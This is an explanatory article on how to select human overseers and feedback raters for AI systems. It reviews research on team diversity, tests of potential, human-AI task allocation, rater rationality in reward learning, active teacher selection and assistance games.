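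Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best programs reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random programs reached 94.53. With step lengths of up to 20, which allow more kinds of program, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. But the programs barely differed in ability. In a typical run, the best one scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random barely lowered the average ability of a group's members. It would lower it more for an employer whose applicants range from expert to hopeless.

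Hong and Page also proved that a random group of problem solvers beats a group of the best individuals if the groups and the pool of candidates are large enough. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one is stuck another can find an improvement, and that one solver is better than all the others.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that this theorem is false as stated, because it overlooks that two solutions can have the same value, and trivial once corrected. She illustrates the proof with a die whose throws each pick one of six problem solvers. A group picked by fifty throws almost certainly includes all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. In 10,000 throws, the best solver almost certainly comes up at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. They get stuck at the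 same points and do no better than one copy alone. The theorem thus compares all the solvers with a single one, and it would apply to hiring only if an employer could draw on many identical copies of each applicant.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but doubts that diversity explains it. When she formed groups of ten programs that differed as much as possible by Hong and Page's measure, the groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. This may only mean that the measure is poor. It is the number of positions at which two lists differ, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same steps.

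A later replication of the models, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to use more varied methods than groups of experts when the problem has many false peaks and there are many possible ways to search. The simulation shows that the top scorers on a test can be redundant as a team, but it doesn't show how often this happens with people.

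Page and Hong returned to the question in an article that Wadley (2024) summarises for the University of Michigan in *Study finds individual tests cannot predict optimal teams*. They argue that if an employer uses an individual test, it should measure how well a team of clones of the applicant would perform. Even this works only for tasks where replacing the worst performer always improves the team, as in a relay race. Software development probably fails this condition. A team of people who are good only at finding bugs would produce little, so a bug finder would rank low on such a test. Yet replacing a team's only bug finder with a better programmer who cannot find bugs would probably make the team worse. An overseer is often in the bug finder's position. For example, Overseer B, with a solo score of only 75, would be a poor choice for a team of clones with no AI.

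### Testing for potential

Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, studied teams whose members work independently and where only the best result counts, as in a design contest. In their model, each candidate's performance varies at random, independently of the others'.

Suppose a company needs a team of five and has two kinds of applicant. Steady people always score 6. Erratic people score 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so they average 3. If the company hires by average score, it picks five steady people, whose best score is always 6. Five erratic people would all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so their best score would average 10 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 8.3.

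Kleinberg and Raghu propose a test of potential, which scores candidates by how good their best result would be, on average, in as many attempts as there are places on the team. With five attempts, a steady person still gets 6 and an erratic person gets 8.3, so the test picks the erratic people. More generally, if a team of *k* people uses its *h* best attempts, each candidate gets *k/h* tries. When the team adds up everybody's work, *h* equals *k*, so each candidate gets one try and the average score is exactly the right test.

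The test of potential does not find the best team in this example, which is a mixed one:

| Steady members | Erratic members | Average best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.63 |
| 1 | 4 | 9.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 8.32 |

One steady person is useful because the team then has a 6 whenever all the others fail. A second steady person adds nothing. No individual score can produce this mix if there are at least five applicants of each kind, because everyone of the same kind gets the same score.

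Kleinberg and Raghu proved that the best possible team is less than 30 times as good as the team their test picks, whatever the team's size. When average scores are used to pick the team, the corresponding limit is k/h, and they showed that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to this in the worst case. For a team of five with one winning attempt, k/h is only 5, so average scores have the better guarantee for small teams. The theorem matters because its limit stays the same as teams grow, while k/h can increase indefinitely. The figure of 30 comes from a proof that uses rough bounds, and the test may usually do much better.

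The best choice of overseers depends mainly on whether anybody can recognise the best attempt. If one overseer finds a security hole in an AI's code and can demonstrate it, the others' failure to find it does no harm, so an organisation should want people who occasionally find what everybody else misses. If the organisation averages its raters' scores or lets them vote, it can't discard the bad attempts, and may be better off with people who perform steadily.

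Sekar, Vojnovic and Yun, in *A Test Score Based Approach to Stochastic Submodular Optimization*, extended the idea to a broader class of teams. A candidate's replication score is the expected result of a team made up of copies of that candidate, each performing independently. If only the best attempt counts, this is the same as the test of potential. They proved that choosing the people with the highest replication scores gives a team whose expected result is within a constant factor of the best team's, whenever the payoff satisfies a certain condition of diminishing returns. If any individual score can achieve this guarantee for a given payoff, the replication score can too.

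Choosing people by average score can produce a weak team even when every member's work counts. One payoff Sekar and colleagues analyse is the square root of the sum of the members' squared scores, which rewards high scores more than a simple sum would. Under this payoff, choosing a team of k people by average score guarantees only 1/√k of the best possible result, or a fifth for a team of 25.

A replication score resembles the team-of-clones test, except that each copy makes a fresh attempt. In Hong and Page's simulation, a copied program takes the same steps and gets stuck in the same place, so it adds nothing. Five copies of an overseer who misses errors through occasional inattention would together catch most of them, but if the overseer does not understand a certain kind of error, all five would miss it.

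### When no individual test works

Kleinberg and Raghu also proved that, for some team tasks, no individual test can reliably pick a good team. Suppose a team's result is the number of different perspectives its members bring to a problem. The candidates come from many schools. Each school teaches six perspectives of its own, and each graduate has learned five of them. A team of five graduates from one school has six perspectives between them, while a team from five different schools has 25. Whatever scores a test gives the candidates, there is a pool of applicants in which the five highest scorers all come from the same school, although a team with 25 perspectives was available. The gap widens as teams get larger.

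The same is true when a team's result is the number of pairs of members who work well together. A test may then pick a team with no such pairs.

Sales records from a Chinese estate agency suggest that such effects matter in practice. *Heterogeneous Complementarity and Team Design* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 52,984 property listings that 484 agents in Beijing handled alone or in pairs between 2011 and 2017. Pairings depended largely on which agents were available when an owner arrived, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a pairing from the firm's reasons for choosing it. A statistical model sorted the agents into six types by traits the firm did not record, such as work style. The best teammates belonged to a type with only moderate solo results, and two agents of this type made the most successful pair. Agents of the type with the best solo results often did worse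 in a pair than alone.

Xu and colleagues estimate that regrouping the agents by type could increase the expected number of deals by about 26.6%, compared with 2.3% for regrouping by gender and 1.0% by education. These are model predictions, not trial results. Social skill may also explain part of the pattern, and it may matter less when the partner is an AI.

If individual tests fail, an organisation can build the team one person at a time. It first hires whoever achieves the best result alone, then repeatedly adds whoever most improves the team's result. If new members never make the result worse, and a person adds no more to a large team than to a smaller team within it, this *greedy* procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible result (exactly 1 − 1/e, proved in 1978). In the example with steady and erratic people, it picks one steady person and then four erratic ones,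 which is the best team. Kleinberg and Raghu proved that it always finds the best team for contests in which each candidate either achieves a fixed score of their own or gets nothing.

With the AI as the first member of the team, each step of the greedy procedure measures what a candidate adds to the AI and the overseers already chosen. The guarantee would hold if, for instance, the result were the number of AI errors that at least one overseer catches, but not if the team decided by majority vote, because a second overseer may then add nothing until a third joins. The procedure also requires the organisation to test each candidate with the existing team, which is the work that individual tests are meant to avoid.

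### Choosing people for a particular AI

Some algorithms do take the AI into account. In *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier together with an allocation system that assigns each case to a team member. For each case, the allocation system gives a weight to every human expert and to the classifier. During training, the team's answer is the weighted mixture of their answers, and training adjusts both the classifier and the weights to make this mixture more accurate. The classifier therefore learns to be accurate mainly on cases that the people find hard. After training, the member with the highest weight decides the case alone.

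Hemmer and colleagues tested the system on classifying 24,783 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, with teams of 2 to 20 simulated experts. Some experts were more accurate on tweets in African-American English and others on the rest. On average, the system's accuracy was 7.92% higher than that of the best expert and 6.76% higher than that of a classifier trained alone. In another experiment, with photographs, they simulated two experts who each knew 90 of 100 categories perfectly, and varied how much their knowledge overlapped. Each expert's solo accuracy stayed the same, so no test of solo accuracy could have distinguished a redundant pair from a varied one. The system made better use of highly varied experts than an earlier method did. It also did better than the best human expert or a classifier alone on chest X-rays, where the experts were real radiologists.

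Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, leave the AI as it is and choose a different group of people for each case. Their method uses a prediction set, a short list of possible answers from the AI that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance, here nearly 100%. It also needs each expert's confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. The selection has four steps:

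1. Every expert gives a first answer.
2. For each answer on the AI's list, the algorithm works out how likely each expert's first answer would be if that answer were correct, and converts this probability into odds.
3. It multiplies together all the odds greater than 1 and provisionally accepts the answer with the highest product.
4. It keeps only the experts whose odds for that answer are greater than 1. They choose again from the AI's list, and the majority decides.

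Suppose the AI's list for a photograph is "cat or dog". One expert, who correctly identifies 90% of cats, says cat, for odds of 9. Two others, who each correctly identify 70% of dogs, say dog, for odds of 2.33 each and a product of 5.4. Because 9 is greater than 5.4, the algorithm provisionally accepts "cat" and keeps only the first expert, although the majority said dog.

Paat and Shen tested this on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, with about 50 human labels for each. A single person was right about 95.24% of the time. The table shows the results with five experts and three image classifiers.

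| Accuracy (%) | DenseNet | ResNet | PreResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96.29 | 92.70 | 94.41 |
| Best earlier human-AI method | 97.93 | 97.23 | 97.56 |
| Experts chosen around the prediction set | 98.48 | 98.48 | 98.10 |

The closest earlier method, a greedy algorithm by Singh and colleagues that considered all ten categories instead of the AI's short list, scored only about 95.2%. The new method also did better than random groups or a majority vote of all the experts, both in this test and on a set of 1,200 deliberately distorted images.

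These results come from simulations, and nobody used the system itself. Paat and Shen modeled how the experts would choose from the list, using confusion matrices estimated from real people's labels. They also assumed that the experts' errors are independent, which they acknowledge may be untrue. The algorithm chooses among the experts only after every expert has labeled every image, so the method saves little work and does not show an employer whom to hire.

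It does suggest a better use for solo tests. A recruiter can estimate a confusion matrix from an ordinary test by recording the answers for each kind of case instead of only the total. Comparing these results with the AI's record would have shown that overseer B, despite the lower total, was right on most of the cases where the AI was unsure. A recruiter who relies on this comparison still has to assume that people judge as well with the AI's answer in front of them as without it.

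## When does a less accurate rater teach the AI more?

The overseers discussed so far help by being right where the AI or their colleagues are wrong. When an AI learns from a rater's choices, the rater's mistakes can help too. People mix up two options more often when the options are close in value, so if a rater's general tendency to make errors is known, the AI can use the rate of mistakes to estimate how far apart the options are. It can't do this with a rater who never makes mistakes.

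### The choice model

Reward learning usually treats people as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably when it is much better. If Δ is the value of option *i* minus the value of option *j*, the chance that a rater prefers *i* is

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where β, the *rationality parameter*, describes how reliable the rater is. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β grows, the rater comes ever closer to always choosing the better option. With β = 1, the chance of choosing the better option is 52% when Δ is 0.1, 73% when Δ is 1 and 95% when Δ is 3.

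*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes several justifications for this model, including that people have to spend energy to find out which option is best. It also argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models. Developers often simplify further by using one β for everybody. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) points out that three well-known projects at OpenAI and Anthropic did this, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

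### What mistakes reveal

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give an example in which option A is worth slightly more than option B. A perfectly rational teacher always picks A, so the AI learns that A is better but not by how much. A less rational teacher usually picks A but sometimes picks B, which lets the AI infer that the gap is small.

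*Fisher information* measures how much one answer can be expected to tell the AI about Δ. It is the square of how fast the chance of an answer changes with Δ, divided by the variance of the answer. If *p* is the chance that the rater picks the better option, the rate of change is βp(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the information is

β²p(1 − p)

A higher β makes choices more sensitive to Δ, which increases the first factor. But it also pushes *p* towards 1, where the AI can predict the answer, which shrinks the second factor. The table shows the result for Δ = 1. Its last column gives the number of independent answers needed to reduce the standard error of the estimate of Δ to 0.1.

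| β | Picks the better option | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

A solo test would put the last rater first. Yet the rater with β = 1, who is wrong more than a quarter of the time, provides about 43 times as much information about Δ. In 100 answers, the rater with β = 10 has a 99.5% chance of making no mistake at all, and a perfect record is about equally likely if Δ is 5. (The answers have to be independent, and a real person who sees the same pair twice will probably remember their first choice. A developer would need to use many similar pairs, or many similar raters.)

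No single β is best for every pair. Information is highest when βΔ is about 2.4, where the rater picks the better option 92% of the time. Less accurate raters provide more information only on pairs that more accurate raters find too easy. When the options are close, at Δ = 0.1, a rater with β = 10 provides 79 times as much information as one with β = 1.

### Where the advantage disappears

When the AI only has to learn which of two options is better, the more accurate rater is the better teacher. At Δ = 1, a single answer from the rater with β = 10 is wrong about one time in 22,000, while the majority of 25 answers from the rater with β = 1 is wrong about one time in 150. The size of Δ matters when the AI has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. For example, knowing only that people prefer A to B and B to C does not settle whether they would rather have B for certain or toss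 a coin between A and C.

Noise that has nothing to do with the values never helps. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first. A rater who sometimes clicks without reading is a noisy copy of the same rater paying attention, so they are never more useful. The rater with β = 1 is not a noisy copy of the rater with β = 10, because someone imitating them would have to flip the β = 10 rater's choices more often on close pairs than on easy ones, without knowing which pairs are close.

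Two raters can therefore have the same accuracy but differ in value. Suppose the rater with β = 2.4 clicks at random on a tenth of the pairs. At Δ = 1, their accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, but the information they provide falls from 0.44 to 0.25, even if the AI accounts for the random clicks. An attentive rater who is right 88% of the time (β is about 1.95) provides 0.41. A test that only counts right answers on such pairs would give both raters the same score.

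The advantage also shrinks if the developer can choose which answers the rater compares. Suppose an answer's value is an unknown weight times some measurable quality, and the developer wants to learn the weight. Doubling β and halving the difference in quality between the two answers leaves the rate of mistakes and the information about the weight unchanged. So a very reliable rater who compares sufficiently similar answers is as informative as an error-prone one who compares very different answers.

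Real raters are probably below the 92% mark on most of the pairs they see. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the disagreement rates that Freedman and colleagues cite imply that each is right between 76% and 87% of the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated reliability scores for the annotators of two public datasets. The mean was 0.65 in one and 0.62 in the other, where scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. These averages combine easy and close pairs, and some disagreement may reflect different tastes. Still, these figures suggest that a more reliable rater would usually teach the AI more, and that the opposite is an exception for easy comparisons.

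### Choosing a teacher for each question

Barnett and colleagues designed an algorithm that picks a teacher for every question. It starts with a probability for each possible set of values. Given a pair of options, it calculates the average error that would remain after each teacher's answer. It asks the teacher whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error, then updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule.

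They tested the algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations. The AI had to learn how much weight people give to cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food by asking 21 simulated teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, to compare pairs of restaurants. After 100 questions, its estimates were more accurate than those of an AI that always asked the teacher with the highest β, one that picked teachers at random, or one that always asked a teacher with β = 1. At first the algorithm mostly chose reliable teachers, because it did not yet know which restaurant in a pair was better. Later it turned to less reliable teachers to learn how much better one restaurant was than the other.

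The number ranges used in this test give error-prone teachers an advantage. Weights ran from −10 to 10, and cleanliness and spiciness from 1 to 10. If the weight on cleanliness is 5 and two otherwise identical restaurants differ by 4 points in cleanliness, Δ is 20, and even a teacher with β = 1 almost never makes a mistake. The AI also knew every teacher's β, and no people took part. The simulation confirms that always asking the most reliable teacher can be a poor strategy, but it doesn't show how often that happens with human raters.

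Reliability also varies by subject, since a lawyer may judge legal answers well and medical ones badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many models assume an annotator's expertise is the same in every context. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each teacher a separate β for each topic and choose the teacher and the pair of answers together. They proved that the teacher with the highest β is not necessarily the most informative in this setting either.

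In a simulation with 20 teachers and 1,000 questions, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was 1.25 when the algorithm chose both the questions and the teachers, 1.48 when it chose only the questions, 2.16 when it chose only the teachers, and 3.30 when it chose neither. Choosing the questions reduced the error more than choosing the teachers did, but choosing both worked best.

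Liu and colleagues also used real ratings from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, estimated β from the data, and let the algorithm pick 5,000 comparisons to learn from. They then used the resulting reward model to pick the best of two to four answers to each question. People had given the picked answers an average score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 when the comparisons were chosen at random. When the algorithm chose only the annotator group, the average was 69.3. With larger batches of comparisons, choosing only the group did slightly worse than random choice.

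These gains are small, and they do not show that less reliable raters helped, because no method in the comparison always asked the most reliable group. The estimates of β also depend on the strong assumption that all 14 groups are equally reliable on one topic, where Liu and colleagues set β to 1 to fix the scale.

### When the AI misjudges the rater

An AI can learn from the rate of mistakes only if it knows β. Because β and Δ appear in the choice model only as a product, a rater who picks the better option 73% of the time might have β = 1 and face a gap of 1, or have β = 2 and face a gap of 0.5. If the AI uses the wrong β for a single rater, all its estimates of Δ are wrong by the same factor, but their order is still right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if people really are Boltzmann-rational, a wrong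 β does not by itself change how the AI ranks policies (plans for what to do in each situation).

That theorem describes what an AI would conclude if it knew exactly how a person behaves. When the AI has only a few answers, a wrong β can do serious harm, and overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a rater with β = 1 makes a mistake on a pair with Δ = 1, which happens 27% of the time. An AI that assumes β = 10 would expect such a mistake only 0.005% of the time under the correct values, so one mistake is almost enough to make it reject them. An AI that assumes β = 0.1 would expect the mistake 48% of the time, so it learns slowly, but a single mistake hardly misleads it.

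Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the AI assigns to it under the true values shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it. They also tested estimating β by giving people a known goal, asking for feedback that serves it, and seeing how often they go wrong. In simulations where the choice model was correct, 20 of these calibration questions were enough for the AI to learn nearly as well as if it had known β.

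They then tried this with seven people, who guided an AI through a grid of coloured squares. The participants either compared two routes or demonstrated one using deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β helped the AI learn from the demonstrations, and helped most when the AI could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, because people made almost no mistakes when comparing routes. Seven participants are too few to show how large such effects usually are, but this is one of the few tests in this literature in which people gave feedback during the experiment.

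In the simulations, demonstrations were also more informative than comparisons when β was high, and less informative when it was low. A demonstration lets a person choose among many possible actions, so an error-prone person often does something that reveals little, while a comparison leaves only two choices. An organisation with unreliable overseers may learn more by asking them narrower questions, such as comparisons.

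### When mistakes follow a pattern

In the choice model, mistakes are random, but many human errors are systematic. In one experiment, psychologists described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about social justice, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

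No fixed β can correct errors of this kind. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated raters who preferred the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. Training on these preferences cut a language model's score on the test questions from 42.4% to about 2%, whether β was fixed at 0.1 or 1. Lowering β weakens every label equally, so the biased labels still outnumber the correct ones.

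Horter and colleagues instead had another language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspicious ones. The trained model answered 67.6% correctly. For 21 kinds of bias that the judging model recognised more than 85% of the time, the method improved the score by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four kinds that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The method works best where an AI can already spot the human's error, which is probably where it needs the human least.

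However, systematic errors can be even more informative than rational behaviour if the AI knows their pattern. In a driving simulation in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. Watching them taught the AI almost nothing about their preferences (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged if they didn't, so the AI gained 0.70 units from watching them.

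Chan and colleagues also proved that in some decision problems, an observer can learn nothing about a person's values from perfectly rational behaviour but everything from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. In the simplest case, a rational person always picks the better of two actions, however small the difference. A Boltzmann-rational person is more likely to pick the better action when the difference is larger, so the observer can work out the difference from the exact probability. The proof assumes that the observer knows this probability, which would take unlimited observations. In small simulated problems, the researchers compared eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. Seven of them taught the AI more than rational behaviour did at one or more levels of severity.

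These gains require the right model of the person. When the AI wrongly treated systematic errors as random noise, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An AI that assumes only random mistakes will conclude that the person doesn't much prefer the larger reward. The AI often did much better than this when it assumed the right kind of irrationality, even if it got the severity wrong.

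These experiments used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that an experimenter cannot give someone a single bias and cannot independently find out what a real person values. A developer who wanted to hire raters for their known biases would face the same problem.

### Deciding whom to ask and when

Reliable raters often cost more, and time spent asking questions is time not spent acting on what the AI already knows. Freedman and colleagues combine these considerations in a model they call the *hidden utility bandit*. (In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown payoffs.) It has three main parts:

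- **items**, each with a value that the AI cannot see;
- **arms**, each of which produces items with fixed probabilities that the AI does not know;
- **teachers**, each with a known β and a known price per question.

At each step, the AI either pulls an arm or pays a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's value, but doesn't learn what that value is. If it pays a teacher, it learns which of two randomly drawn items the teacher prefers. It aims to collect as much value as possible after subtracting what it pays teachers, with later steps counting for less. All the teachers share the same values and differ only in reliability and price.

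Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, tracks how likely each combination of item values and arm probabilities is. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and takes the action with the best average result. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm plans only one question ahead and never has to decide when to stop asking. Planning is feasible here because the teachers follow a fixed choice rule. If they could adapt to the AI or teach it deliberately, the problem would be NEXP-complete, which is what makes general team planning so hard.

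In the main test, the AI recommended conferences to a student who wanted relevant papers. The arms were three conferences, the items were three types of paper, and the teachers were three simulated professors. Freedman and colleagues compared their algorithm with several simpler ones over 1,000 steps:

- choosing all actions at random, or recommending random conferences without asking anybody;
- mixing recommendations and questions to one professor for 50, 100 or 200 steps, and then always recommending the conference that seemed best;
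- planning when to ask, but leaving the choice of professor to chance.

Active Teacher Selection earned the most and estimated the papers' values most accurately. Two of the methods with a fixed learning period found the best conference about as often, but earned less because they spent longer exploring. The version that could not choose its professor usually failed to find the best conference.

In this last result, the benefit of choosing the right teacher probably came mostly from avoiding two professors who were, in effect, guessing. The professors were extreme cases, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The second professor, with β = 0.01, picks a paper type worth 8 points more than another only 52% of the time. In theory this professor's mistakes could reveal the size of a gap, but it would take about 40,000 answers to tell a gap of 8 from a gap of 6. The methods with a fixed learning period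 also relied on the second professor, which makes them weak baselines.

In a second experiment, the options were two Covid-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and the "teachers" were medical tests: a cheap, inaccurate symptom survey, an expensive, accurate PCR test, and an antigen test in between. Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. But an algorithm that chose among the three options at random and never tested anybody earned slightly more, probably because it avoided the cost of testing. It never found out which vaccine was better. Whether asking a teacher is worthwhile depends on how long the AI can use the answer.

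Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. If a rater picks the better option with probability *P*, then ln(P / (1 − P)) equals βΔ. Suppose one rater is right 73% of the time and another 92% of the time on the same pair. Their values of βΔ are 1.0 and 2.4, so the second rater's β is 2.4 times the first's, whatever Δ is. To find each β itself, the developer must know Δ for at least one pair. In a simulated check with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish a good rater from a useless one, but much too coarse to measure a β of 0.01.

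With real people, the method would also mistake unusual preferences for unreliability, since a rater who wants something different will often pick the option the others consider worse. Freedman and colleagues warn that β estimates could be biased against people of a particular education, seniority or cultural background. A system that relied on such estimates might rarely ask these people anything and so not learn what they know.

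## How should an overseer act when the AI is learning from them?

The teachers in the hidden utility bandit answer by a fixed rule, without considering what the AI will conclude from their answers. Real overseers often know that an AI is learning from them and can choose their actions to teach it. For example, making a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee, because the robot doesn't learn where the spare coffee is or what to do when something goes wrong.

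### Assistance games

The coffee example comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is reward learning from observed behaviour, and it usually assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching. The cooperative version, now better known as an assistance game, drops this assumption. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff,

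R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

which depends on the state of the environment *s*, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

An assistance game is a team problem in which the human's action is also a message, as in Witsenhausen's problem. The team earns more reward when the robot knows θ, so the human has reason to teach and the robot to learn, even though the model doesn't require either.

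### Why the best performance can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot expects an expert demonstration, in which the human makes the most valuable pair of items. An expert makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all the choices are equally good, and the expert makes one of each. If all values of θ were equally likely to begin with, a robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

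Now take a human with θ = 0.49, who likes staples very slightly better.

| Human makes | Value now | Robot then makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples scores higher now, but it makes a weak preference look strong. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. In general, the total is 92θ after two paperclips, 92(1 − θ) after two staples, and 51 after one of each, so one of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot does not need to change its rule when people start to behave like this, because one of each still means that θ is close to 0.5.

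The example proves the theorem that in some assistance games, expert demonstration is not the human's best response, even to a robot that expects an expert. In team theory's terms, the expert and the robot that learns from experts are not even person-by-person optimal in these games. The theorem does not show how often this happens or how large the loss is. In this example, the loss is nearly 11% of the total for someone who barely has a preference and zero for anyone with a clear one. Averaged over all values of θ, it is 0.27 out of 69.

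Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit from instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task, where a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstration included a visit to the other good area as well. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot came closer to the best possible result after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

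Teaching worked best when the robot's model of its teacher allowed for some mistakes. If the model assumes perfect behaviour, it predicts the same path for many different preferences, so the human can't signal which one is theirs. The robot learns nothing if the model assumes random behaviour.

### Teaching that the AI expects, and teaching that it only imagines

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if they just pursue their goal and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that teach the robot what that goal is. The robot can interpret a person's actions literally, or *pragmatically*, by assuming the person chose them to inform it.

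*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calculates what happens when a pedagogic human works with a pragmatic robot. In the example, a human wants to cook soup but can't say so, and the robot believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot fails to work out the goal from this, but a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

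They also computed how often the pair would cook the right dish when there are four recipes and the robot starts with no idea which one the human wants:

| Human's reliability | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Raising the human's β from 1 to 5 adds 22 percentage points in the literal pair but 68 in the pair where the AI treats the human's actions as messages. If this holds for real overseers, a reliable person helps the second kind of AI much more. But no people took part, and the calculation assumes that both sides know the same code. Fisac and colleagues point out that several codes can work equally well. For example, if pressing a blue button makes the robot fetch the red object, people who want the red object should press blue. A new overseer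 would have to guess which code the AI uses.

The AI can also be wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot learns whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, puts the chance that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person was only going for a walk.

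Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of error is never the better one to make. In any game with a shared payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic robot;
2. pedagogic human, literal robot;
3. literal human, literal robot;
4. literal human, pragmatic robot.

The proof changes one member of the pair at a time. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot improve the result. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because the purpose of teaching is to help the robot learn. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot improve the result either. A literal robot that misses a pedagogic human's lesson (the second pair) therefore never does worse than a pragmatic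 robot that imagines a lesson in a literal human's behavior (the fourth).

They then tested this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid whose coloured tiles were either safe or took away points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and earned a bonus for what the learner achieved afterwards. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot with literal people inferred the rules less accurately than a literal robot with people who were teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

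One reason is that people differ. The teaching model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in this simulation, so the mix explains only part of the result.

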